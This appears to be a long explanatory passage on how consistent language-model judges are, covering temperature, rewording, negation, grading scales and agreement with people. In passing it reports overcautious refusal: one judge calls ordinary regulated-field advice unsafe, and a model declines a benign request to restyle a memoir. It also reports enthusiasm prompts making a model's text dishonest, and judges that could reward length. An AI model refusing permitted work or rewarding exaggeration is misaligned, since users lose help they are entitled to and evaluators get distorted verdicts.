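| None (the original) | Does this text mention risk? Answer yes or no. |
| Repeated call | Does this text mention risk? Answer yes or no. |
| Rewording | Is there any mention of risk in this text? Answer yes or no. |
| Reversal | Does this text contain no mention of risk? Answer yes or no. |
| Answer format | Does this text mention risk? Answer A for no or B for yes. |

(A yes to the reversed question counts as a no to the original.) Any of these changes can reverse a verdict, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

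### The same question twice

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token at random according to them. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how random the choice is. If "yes" scores *d* points more than "no", and the model can't answer anything else, then

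P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When *d* is 0.4 and T is 1, the model outputs yes 60 percent of the time, so two calls give the same verdict only 52 percent of the time. Lowering T to 0.1 raises these figures to 98 and 96 percent. When T is 0, the model always outputs the token with the highest score.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same texts three times with identical instructions, at a temperature of 0.6. In one task, the models decided whether each of 5,212 summaries was factually consistent with its article. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs, and the models' accuracy against human labels. (Accuracy here is the average of two percentages, one for the consistent summaries and one for the inconsistent ones.)

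| Model | Alpha across runs | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

If half of the verdicts were yes, an alpha of 0.326 would mean that two runs agree on about 66 percent of summaries, and an alpha of 0.788 would mean that they agree on about 89 percent. The models were less consistent when picking the better of two chatbot conversations or declaring a tie. Even Qwen 3, the most consistent model, gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the pairs. Adding worked examples to the instructions or asking for step-by-step reasoning made no real difference to consistency on the summaries.

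The models also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and all three models had low alphas for fluency. The summaries themselves may be part of the reason, because alpha can be low when most texts deserve the same rating.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found that verdicts were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate with sampling turned off. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that turning it off reduces accuracy, because the differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs. Taking a majority vote improved accuracy more clearly, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but tripled the computation. Voting may help because a model that reasons before it answers can reach different verdicts through different lines of reasoning, and with sampling off it follows only one of them.

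### What a temperature of zero does not fix

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but a model can still give different answers to the same question. Companies that host models process many requests together, and when two answers are nearly tied, small rounding differences between calls can determine which one the model gives. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked 25 models each question twice in identical words, with all but one model at a temperature of zero. The two calls agreed at least 99 percent of the time in 33 of the 98 combinations of model and task that they could score. In the worst case, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated only 63 percent of its ratings of summaries' coherence.

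The software used to call a model also affects how consistently it repeats its ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated 99.8 percent of its coherence ratings when Bellibatlu and colleagues called it directly, but 68.4 percent when they used an agent program that sent it fifty items at a time and gave them no control over the temperature. An evaluator therefore needs to measure consistency in the setup that will produce the real verdicts.

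A temperature of zero also hides near ties. A model that gives yes a slightly higher probability than no will repeat that answer as consistently as one that gives yes a much higher probability, and a slight rewording may be enough to change the answer to no.

### The same question in other words

JudgeSense mainly tests *prompt sensitivity*, which is how much a model's verdicts change when the same question is worded differently. It has 880 items in four tasks, with labels from existing human studies. Models judge whether a statement is factually accurate, how coherent a summary is, which of two passages is more relevant to a query, and which of two responses is better. Each task has five wordings of its question, and each item comes with two of them. For example, an item in the factual accuracy task may come with "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following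 statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The share of items on which the two verdicts match is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording, because some verdicts would have changed if the model had seen the same wording twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore subtract the model's agreement with itself:

change in agreement = agreement between wordings − agreement between identical calls

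Suppose a model says yes to a text with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other. By the same arithmetic as for two independent judges, the change in agreement is −(p − q)², averaged over the texts. This change is negative whenever the wording has any effect, so Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that its size matters more than whether it differs from zero.

The formula also shows how noise can hide sensitivity. Suppose a rewording moves a model from favoring yes by 0.4 points to favoring no by 0.4 points. At temperature 0, the verdict flips every time and the change in agreement is −1. At temperature 1, the yes rate falls from 60 to 40 percent and the change is only −0.04, although the rewording affected the scores just as much. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the model agreed with itself less than 90 percent of the time, which excludes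 11 of the 98 combinations. The averages for the rest are as follows.

| Task | Possible answers | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Factual accuracy | yes or no | −0.057 |
| Better response | A or B | −0.045 |
| More relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 |

Coherence ratings were by far the least stable. Rewording changed about 18 more ratings in every hundred than repetition did, though most of the changes were of a single point. A five-point scale has more answers to switch between than a binary one, and when the researchers merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the figure shrank to −0.074. That is still the largest of the four, but most of the gap came from the scale. A binary answer can also hide instability, since it stays the same when a confident yes becomes a hesitant one.

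The drop in agreement varied widely between models. On coherence, it was 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were not reliably better, at least among three Qwen 3 models, where the largest did no better on relevance than the smallest. The 25 models come from only eight developers, and results for models from the same developer are not independent. After accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a drop of more than 0.02, the smallest they considered important, only for coherence and factual accuracy. They tested no OpenAI models and few of the largest models from other companies, so the strongest current judges may do better.

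### Unstable verdicts or unreadable answers

Hua and colleagues, whose work Bellibatlu and colleagues discuss, argue that much of models' reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers, including rigid answer matching. A program that looks for the letter "B" will reject "the second one", so a wording that prompts longer answers can lower a model's score without changing its choices. Hua and colleagues found that scores varied less across wordings when a language model marked the answers instead.

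Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this finding concerns the models taking a test, whereas JudgeSense examines the model that marks it. If a judge replaces the matching program, evaluators still need to know how much the judge's verdicts depend on wording. This is a fair reply, but JudgeSense also uses strict matching and counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 33 percent of relevance questions under one wording and 12 percent under the other. The researchers accept that its apparent sensitivity on that task is largely due to the format of its answers, and leave it out of their averages.

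However, rigid matching can't explain the main result, because no model gave unreadable answers on coherence more than 1 percent of the time. It may explain part of the much smaller effect on relevance, where some of the models that remain in the average gave unreadable answers 8 or 9 percent of the time.

### Reversed questions and a lean towards yes

Some American judges decide what a law or contract means by asking how ordinary speakers would understand its words. In a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered installing a trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what "landscaping" ordinarily means. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models give stable answers to this kind of question. The researchers put 138 insurance disputes to 15 models and asked about each in nine ways.

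All nine wordings produced the same verdict, covered or not covered, in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The following table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often each wording's verdict differed from the majority verdict of the nine.

| Question (shortened) | Against the majority |
|---|---|
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
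| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Choose: A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | 39% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | 24% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |

A lean towards yes would explain some of these reversals. Suppose the facts of a dispute favor coverage for John by 0.4 points, but the model adds 1 point to "yes" whatever the question. It then answers yes to "Is John covered?" by 1.4 points. It also answers yes to "Is John not covered?", by 0.6 points, because the added point outweighs the 0.4 points against, so the two answers contradict each other. An evaluator who can see the scores can cancel the lean by taking half their difference, (1.4 − 0.6) / 2, which recovers the 0.4 points that came from the facts.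 This fails if the word "not" has no effect on the model's scores, because both are then 1.4 and the difference is zero.

A model that always answers yes and always picks option A would call John covered under five of the nine wordings and not covered under the other four, whatever the facts. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes. It said yes to the plain question every time, so it would have looked perfectly consistent to an evaluator who used only that question.

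Larger models' answers also changed with the wording. When the statement changed from "John is covered" to "John is not covered", the share of disputes that the 70-billion-parameter instruction-trained Llama model judged to be covered changed by 46 percentage points. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but on average between one and two of its nine answers still disagreed with the others. The wording also affected how well the answers matched those of about 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. The large Llama model's answers correlated moderately with people's for the plain question, but negatively for one of the versions with a negation.

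Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages because some lawyers had argued that exposure to vast amounts of text was enough. Newer models may handle negation much better. The people in the comparison also answered only one form of the question, and many might be confused by "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" Changing the answer when the plain question's options are reversed is harder to excuse, because "no or yes" means the same as "yes or no" and people have no trouble with it.

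A model can appear to reverse its judgment because researchers recorded its answers wrongly. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense partly for this reason. One of its questions asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate, while in the other wordings "yes" meant that. The program compared the raw answers, so a model that answered both questions correctly appeared to contradict itself. The researchers noticed that the apparent flip rate was almost the same for every model, which suggested a fault in the test.

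The earlier version also always showed the correct response first, so a model that picked A every time would have scored perfectly. The new version shows each pair in both orders. The typical model now picks A about half the time, so it has no strong overall preference for the first position, although its choice on individual pairs may still depend on the order.

### Changing the scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The models could use fractions, so equivalent scores were possible on all three scales. The researchers converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 and measured agreement between scales with the intraclass correlation. It averaged about 0.95 for judging whether a text was toxic, but 0.74 for rating the quality of chatbot answers. For the weakest model,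 Mistral 7B, the correlation for chatbot answers was 0.48.

Some of this inconsistency may come from random sampling rather than the change of scale, because the models ran at a temperature of 1. Without repeated calls on the same scale, we can't tell how much. Subtracting each model's agreement with itself, as JudgeSense does, would have separated the two effects.

Li and colleagues also collected scores from twelve graduate students for 150 of the items. The models' and students' average scores agreed most closely on the 0–5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. The researchers favor 0–5 for this reason, but its advantage over 0–100 is small, and the best scale varied by task. It was 0–10 for chatbot answers and 0–100 for the similarity of two sentences, though each of these comparisons used only 25 items. The results support keeping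 one scale throughout a study more than they support any particular scale.

### Separating wording from poor measurement

When a model's scores change with the wording of its instructions, the problem may be the wording, or the model may be bad at judging that quality however it is asked. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, try to distinguish these using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. They treat each text as a student and each version of the instructions as an exam question.

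The model assumes that text *j* has a hidden quality θⱼ, which is the same under every version of the instructions. The probability that version *p* gives the text a score of at least *k* is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ)))

The threshold βₚₖ is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring *k* or more, so a stricter version of the instructions has higher thresholds. The discrimination αₚ controls how sharply the version separates texts on either side of a threshold. Choi and colleagues fit this model to the scores from four versions of each set of instructions: the original, one with typing errors such as "tsak" for "task", one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms, such as "assess" for "evaluate".

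They then calculate two figures. For the first, C_V, they measure how widely the estimated quality varies among texts with the same score, and compare this spread across the four versions. A C_V above 0.10 suggests that the wording matters. The other figure is the *marginal reliability*,

ρ = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average uncertainty)

which is low when the scores don't pin down the quality of the texts. Choi and colleagues require at least 0.70. Three results for summaries show how the figures work together:

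| Model and quality judged | C_V | ρ | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, relevance | 0.05 | 0.92 | None found |
| GPT-4o mini, fluency | 0.60 | 0.89 | Wording |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, factual consistency | 0.07 | 0.55 | Poor measurement |

The two problems seem to need different remedies. In a test on chatbot dialogues, more detailed definitions lowered GPT-4o's C_V for naturalness from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the model to reason first lowered it to 0.01. But asking GPT-4o mini to reason first raised its C_V from 0.21 to 0.47, so reasoning does not make every model more stable. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised ρ for every model on naturalness, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

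C_V can miss a change in how strictly a model scores. Suppose a rewording makes a model stricter by one point, so that every 5 becomes a 4, every 4 a 3 and every 3 a 2. The same texts still share a score, so the spread within each score is unchanged and C_V is zero. But an auditor who counts texts with a score of at least 4 would get a very different total. The thresholds βₚₖ would show the shift, so it would be useful to report them too.

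Marginal reliability also depends on how much the texts differ, which Zhu criticized in similar coefficients. If nearly all the chatbot replies were understandable, this could explain why all seven models had a ρ below 0.70 when judging whether a reply was understandable. Because θ comes entirely from the model's own scores, a model that consistently rewarded length instead of quality could do well on both figures.

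### A paraphrase or a new description

A changed verdict counts against a model only if the question stayed the same. Choi and colleagues treat replacing a few words as a variation of the same instrument, and rewriting whole sentences as a new instrument that needs its own tests. This is a sensible precaution, but the size of an edit does not reliably show whether the meaning changed. One of their synonym swaps replaces "consistent" with "coherent", which are separate qualities in the summary ratings. A consistent summary matches the facts in the article, and a coherent one has sentences that fit together.

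Bellibatlu and colleagues use a program to check that two wordings allow the same answers, point in the same direction and name the same quality. They acknowledge that no independent judge, human or model, has confirmed that the two wordings in each of their 40 pairs call for the same judgment.

A rule based on clear cases would be more useful. Two wordings express the same predicate if no text clearly satisfies one and clearly fails the other. A researcher can apply this rule by trying to write such a text. If one exists, the rewording expresses a new predicate, and different verdicts may both be correct. If the wordings could differ only in which borderline texts they fit, the rewording is a paraphrase, and a change in the verdict counts as prompt sensitivity.

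By this rule, "Is there any mention of risk in this text?" is a paraphrase of "Does this text mention risk?" Readers may disagree about whether an implied danger counts, but either answer applies to both questions. "Does this text warn of a risk?" is a new predicate. The sentence "The new sprinklers have removed the risk of fire" clearly mentions risk without warning of one, so a model that answers yes to the first two questions and no to the third has made no mistake.

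Rewording an ambiguous description needs more care, because the new wording may allow only one of its readings. "Mentions risk", for example, can mean only explicit mentions or include implied ones. "If our largest customer left, we would have to close a factory" clearly fits the broad reading but not the narrow one. "Does this text mention risk, even by implication?" allows only the broad reading, so it is a new, more precise predicate. It may well be a better one, but it doesn't belong among paraphrases whose verdicts a researcher averages.

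The rule applies to answer formats too. "Does this text mention risk?" and "How strongly does this text emphasize risk, from 0 to 10?" are different questions. A forty-page report that names one risk in a footnote clearly mentions risk but hardly emphasizes it, so a model that answers yes to the first question and 1 to the second is being consistent.

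## How far different models agree with one another and with people

Models may disagree with each other even when each gives the same verdict every time it judges the same text. How often they disagree depends on the description, the texts and the models, so their agreement rate on one task is a poor guide to their agreement on another.

### Specific criteria and broad rules

*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find flaws in plans for new software features. The agents read early proposals for projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, and judges compare their comments with 1,726 criteria drawn from what expert reviewers wrote about the same proposals. Each criterion describes one flaw or one fix. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every criterion three times for each of 23 agents. Across the 39,698 sets of nine verdicts, Fleiss' kappa was 0.836.

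Agreement was much lower in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, where Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each of 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each model read the entire spec, the user's request and the response. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42.

Kappa was higher in SLR-Eval than on the Model Spec because pairs of verdicts disagreed less often, about 6 percent of the time compared with 28 percent. The difference in prevalence would have the opposite effect. Kappa implies that about 24 percent of verdicts were positive in SLR-Eval, compared with 40 percent on the Model Spec, and a more lopsided split lowers kappa when the rate of disagreement is the same.

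SLR-Eval counts each model three times, which slightly inflates its agreement figure because 9 of the 36 pairs among the nine verdicts compare a model with itself. Even if every model repeated itself perfectly, different models would have to agree 92 percent of the time to produce the reported average of 94 percent. Agreement of 92 percent gives a kappa of about 0.78. On a sample of 852 verdicts, kappa between pairs of models was 0.76 to 0.82.

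The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the rest. Models drafted SLR-Eval's criteria, and two researchers checked each one. Each criterion had to test one point and make clear which near misses earn no credit. The instructions also settle doubtful cases by requiring judges to count partial coverage as a no and to infer nothing the agent didn't write.

A judge applying the Model Spec has to decide which of its many principles matter, what they mean and which takes priority. One response explained how banks assess loans with a simplified example. Claude accepted it as educational, but o3 rejected it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. In another case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, citing a principle that lets a model push back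 politely, as a conscientious employee would, while Claude disapproved, citing an exception that lets models transform material users supply.

Still, these two studies differ in more than their questions. In the Model Spec study, the researchers had language models write requests to force a choice between two values, which makes for hard cases, and they used older models as judges. Within the Model Spec itself, Ahmed and colleagues found the rule on refusals, which asks for roughly one sentence and no preaching, straightforward to evaluate, but they give no agreement figure for it.

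### The same criterion on different texts

A cleaner comparison keeps the judges and the criterion the same and changes the texts. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score 200 outputs on each of several criteria. On factual correctness, the three models agreed more about answers to questions (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68) than about summaries (0.55).

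Dalerci and colleagues suggest that answers are easier to check because they are shorter and more constrained, whereas judges have more latitude in deciding whether a summary represents its source accurately. This is plausible, but alpha would also be lower for the summaries if they differed less in correctness than the answers did.

Random variation between calls was too small to explain the three judges' disagreement. When GPT-4o mini scored the same output ten times on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its scores averaged about 0.05. The standard deviation across the three judges averaged between 0.10 and 0.22, depending on the criterion.

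### Six criteria and two kinds of request

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) varied both the criteria and the texts. The six judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command A. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every response: whether it refuses, is safe, is helpful, explains itself, gives enough warnings, and handles cultural cues appropriately.

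GPT-4o mini wrote the responses to two groups of requests. The first group had 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether an applicant should get a credit card. The second had 56 requests involving more obvious harms such as violence, self-harm and crime. The researchers translated everything into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu with Google Translate to see whether each judge gave the same verdict in every language. They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite each response in the first group in ten ways, but skipped the second group because most of its responses were standard refusals or disclaimers.

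The table gives the lowest and highest alphas across the six languages for different judges, and across the six models for a single judge.

| Criterion | Different judges, advice | Different judges, violence | One judge, translations, advice | One judge, translations, violence | One judge, paraphrases, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.00 to 0.86 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.82 |
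| Explanation | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.20 to 0.99 | 0.24 to 0.47 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.77 | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.58 |
| Warnings | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.65 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.53 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.74 |
| Safety | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 | 0.09 to 0.58 | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.08 to 0.65 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.09 to 0.75 | 0.02 to 0.80 | 0.21 to 0.74 |

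(The paper's between-judge figures for advice are identical in French and Farsi for all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.)

Agreement depends on both the criterion and the texts. With the same judges and the same violent requests, alpha in English was 0.90 for refusal and 0.03 for cultural sensitivity. With the same judges and the same question about safety, alpha was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for advice.

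Some of the contrast between the two groups comes from how common each verdict was. On helpfulness in English, pairs of judges agreed about 90 percent of the time in both groups, yet alpha was 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for violence. These figures imply that one verdict made up about 93 percent of all verdicts on advice. The low alpha means the judges didn't agree about the few exceptions.

### How 99.89 percent agreement can give an alpha of zero

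The most extreme case is judging whether a piece of advice was a refusal. Command A's and Gemma's verdicts each matched across languages 99.89 percent of the time, but alpha was 0.00 for both. A single verdict that differs from all the rest is enough to produce these figures.

There were 300 responses in six languages, so each judge gave 1,800 verdicts. Suppose that a judge called one version of one response a refusal and said no to everything else. Six languages form 15 pairs, and 5 of these would disagree for that response. Averaged over all 300 responses, the observed disagreement is

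Dₒ = (5/15) / 300 = 1/900

or 0.11 percent. Alpha's estimate of the disagreement expected from luck, with one yes and 1,799 noes, is

Dₑ = (2 × 1 × 1,799) / (1,800 × 1,799) = 1/900

The observed and expected disagreement are equal, so alpha is 1 − 1 = 0. If the judge had also called a second version of the same response a refusal, agreement would have dropped slightly, to 99.82 percent, but alpha would have risen to 0.20. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict all 1,800 times, so its expected disagreement was zero and its alpha is undefined.

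We can learn almost nothing about the judges from these figures, because GPT-4o mini refused hardly any requests for advice and the judges therefore had hardly any refusals to recognize. The same problem arose with the collection that apparently contained no requests for knowledge. Among the violent requests, where refusals were common, all six judges had alphas of at least 0.86.

### What the translations and paraphrases can show

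Judges changed some verdicts when a response was translated, but the study doesn't show how much of this inconsistency was due to language. The researchers ran the judges at their default temperatures and didn't give a judge the same text twice, so some verdicts would probably have changed without any translation. The translation software may also have altered some responses.

The paraphrases are a bigger problem because several of the ten changed properties that the judges had to assess. One made the response more cautious, which may add something that counts as a warning. Another compressed it to a sentence or two, which can easily remove an explanation. A judge that finds an explanation in the long version but not in the short one may therefore be right both times. This could be why judges were much less consistent about explanations across paraphrases (0.24 to 0.47) than across translations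 (0.63 to 0.97).

### Warnings and cultural sensitivity

For violent requests, the judges agreed moderately about warnings and hardly at all about cultural sensitivity. A warning is usually a sentence that a judge can point to, but cultural sensitivity has no such marker. The judges had to decide whether a response shows "accurate, respectful, prompt-relevant handling of cultural cues", which combines three standards, and they had no instructions on how to weigh them.

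Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini's explanations and found that it sometimes checked only whether cultural cues were present and sometimes looked for discrimination or stereotyping. The paper also prints a sample verdict in which an unnamed judge called a loan decision culturally sensitive partly because it used the Indian rupee symbol. The instructions also don't specify how to judge a short refusal that ignores the cultural details in a request, so one judge could answer yes because it contains nothing disrespectful while another answers no because it handles no cues. This may be why judges agreed on only 54 percent of the English responses to violent requests, about as often as if they had tossed coins.

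For advice, the judges agreed little about either criterion. The question about warnings was whether a response gave "enough" of them, so judges who noticed the same sentence could still disagree about whether it was enough. Often the advice had no warning, and a judge had to notice that it was missing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Gemini was better at detecting appropriate content than at identifying what was missing. In the sample verdict on the loan decision, the judge said there were no warnings but added that none were needed.

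Much of the disagreement about warnings came from Command A, which was far more likely than the other models to judge that a response had enough warnings and agreed with them only 59 percent of the time. The other five agreed with one another about 94 percent of the time, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.47, as calculated from the paper's averages for each judge. Agreement on cultural sensitivity, however, stays low whichever model is left out, with an average kappa for advice below 0.2.

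### Strict and lenient judges

Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, and agreed with the other judges on safety only 45 percent of the time. GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own work, gave the same safety verdict on all 1,800 versions of the advice. Without Haiku, agreement on safety rises to about 93 percent, but the average kappa is still only about 0.07, because the remaining judges rarely called anything unsafe and didn't agree on what to flag when they did.

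A model may score strictly because of how it reads the criterion. Dalerci and colleagues found that when the criterion was faithfulness to a source, GPT-4o mini gave the lowest score of their three judges on 90 percent of outputs. It counted a causal claim as unfaithful unless the source stated the link explicitly, even if the answer matched the reference answer exactly. Llama accepted claims that a reader could infer. Human readers can disagree in the same way about whether a text mentions a risk that it only implies. Dalerci and colleagues argue that the stricter reading suits public administration, where going beyond the source can do harm.

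Adjusting judges' thresholds can correct for differences in strictness, but judges often differ in other ways too. In verdicts on the Model Spec, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 percent and o3 flagged 35.5 percent. If o3 were just a more lenient version of Claude, it would have flagged only responses that Claude also flagged, and the two would have disagreed on 12.6 percent of responses. They disagreed on 32.5 percent. Together with the flag rates, this implies that Claude but not o3 flagged about 22.5 percent of responses, and o3 but not Claude flagged about 10 percent.

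Gemini and o3 were almost equally strict overall but still disagreed on 23 percent of responses. Claude was clearly the strictest of the three on average, and an audit that used only Claude would have reported about a third more violations than one that used o3. The researchers' conclusion that no judge was consistently strict or lenient therefore holds only for individual cases, such as the loan example, where Claude was the more permissive judge.

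### How well models match people

On SLR-Eval's specific criteria, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Two human reviewers both judged 852 items and agreed on 89.6 percent of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. A single model verdict matched a human reviewer's 89.9 percent of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.74. Pairs of models agreed slightly more often, 91.3 to 93.4 percent of the time.

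How closely models agree with people on broader descriptions seems to depend on the description. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on five qualities, and no judge rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the responses. Contreras averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models and correlated the judges' averages with the people's.

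| Quality | Correlation between people and judges | 95% interval | Reliability of people's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness (adapts, structures, engages) | 0.59 | 0.06 to 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.82 | 0.31 |
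| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.59 | 0.31 |

The judges matched people much better on guardedness than on deference, partly because people's ratings of deference were noisier. Even a judge that perfectly captured what people had in common would be expected to reach a correlation of only about √0.31, or 0.56, for deference, compared with √0.62, or 0.79, for guardedness. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because people's ratings of verbosity were as unreliable as their ratings of deference, and the judges still reached 0.53 on verbosity. Perhaps deference is harder to judge because it often consists of not giving an opinion, which is harder to notice in a text than a refusal.

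With only 25 models, though, the intervals overlap widely, and the true order could be different. The correlations compare averages for whole models, so they don't measure how often a judge and a person would agree about a single response.

Judges and people can apply a word differently even when their ratings correlate fairly well. The judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words in a response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Contreras treats this as an example of judges relying on length. Some of the gap must be due to noise, because people's ratings could hardly have correlated with anything above 0.56.

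### People relabel the cases that divided the models

When models disagree, people may find the same cases hard. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three models rewrite about 2,000 news articles, both as summaries and as short stories told by a narrator such as a victim, neighbor or journalist. The two models that hadn't written a text then judged it for six kinds of distortion, such as leaving out who committed a harmful act. If they found one, they also judged whether the narrator's point of view warranted it. A victim's point of view can warrant leaving out facts the victim couldn't have known, but no narrator's point of view warrants removing the person responsible for a crime.

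Judges disagreed on 65.9 percent of the verdicts about responsibility that involved a perpetrator and on 2.7 percent of the others. The difference is probably exaggerated. Judges recorded whom a distortion concerned only after finding one, so the second group seems to include all the cases in which both judges found no distortion.

The three authors then independently relabeled 50 cases on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' verdicts. They could choose "warranted", "not warranted" or "no distortion". On the 32 cases where the models had disagreed about whether there was a distortion, Fleiss' kappa among the authors was 0.38. On the 18 where the models had disagreed about whether a distortion was warranted, it was −0.07. Pairs of authors chose the same label about 30 percent of the time on those 18 cases, slightly less than the 34 percent expected by chance.

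The authors differed in strictness just as the models did:

| Author | Warranted | Not warranted | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| A2 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| A3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Park and colleagues conclude that people converge on whether a distortion occurred but disagree about whether it was warranted. "Converge" is too strong, since kappa was 0.38 and all three authors agreed on only 13 of 32 cases. The authors also relabeled no cases on which the models had agreed, so we can't tell whether people disagree more where models do. The results do show that replacing the models with careful people wouldn't have settled these cases, because even the people who wrote the definition of "warranted" couldn't apply it consistently.

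### Words that affect a model's writing in unexpected ways

A model and a person may also associate different things with the same word. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) studied how a word such as "enthusiastic" in a prompt affects a model's writing. They tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small models that are now several generations old.

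For each word, the researchers had the model write texts with that word in the prompt. They then calculated which small change to the model's internal representation of a plain prompt without the word would make those texts more likely, and averaged this change over 100 prompts. If the average changes for two words point in nearly the same direction, the words should affect the writing in similar ways. Three people separately said whether they would expect one word to bring about the other. The researchers looked for pairs that were similar for the model but that all three people found unexpected.

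Finally, they tested these pairs on real outputs. Llama wrote articles from a plain prompt and from a prompt asking for enthusiasm, and GPT-4 judged the enthusiastic article more dishonest than the plain one 97 percent of the time. In one example, the enthusiastic version of an article about the James Webb Space Telescope announced the discovery of water vapor on Mars as a possible sign of life. Llama's attempts to make texts humorous also made them more demeaning in every test. For pairs the method flagged in this writing task, Llama's texts shifted in the predicted direction 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 48 percent for pairs chosen only because people found them unexpected.

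The 97 percent comes from comparing pairs of texts, so many of the enthusiastic articles may have been only slightly more dishonest than the plain ones. The experiment also tested how models write, and a model may interpret a word differently when judging a text than when writing one. GPT-4 judged much as people did. On the three quarters of 200 examples where all three human annotators gave the same answer, it agreed with them 97 percent of the time.

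Jones and colleagues worry that if the same association affected a model's judgments, the model might treat exaggeration as a normal part of enthusiasm and reward it. Developers who trained another model on those verdicts would then reinforce the tendency. They did not test this, but their finding is a reason to check a judge's verdicts on the word of interest and also on words that people consider unrelated to it.

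### Shared mistakes

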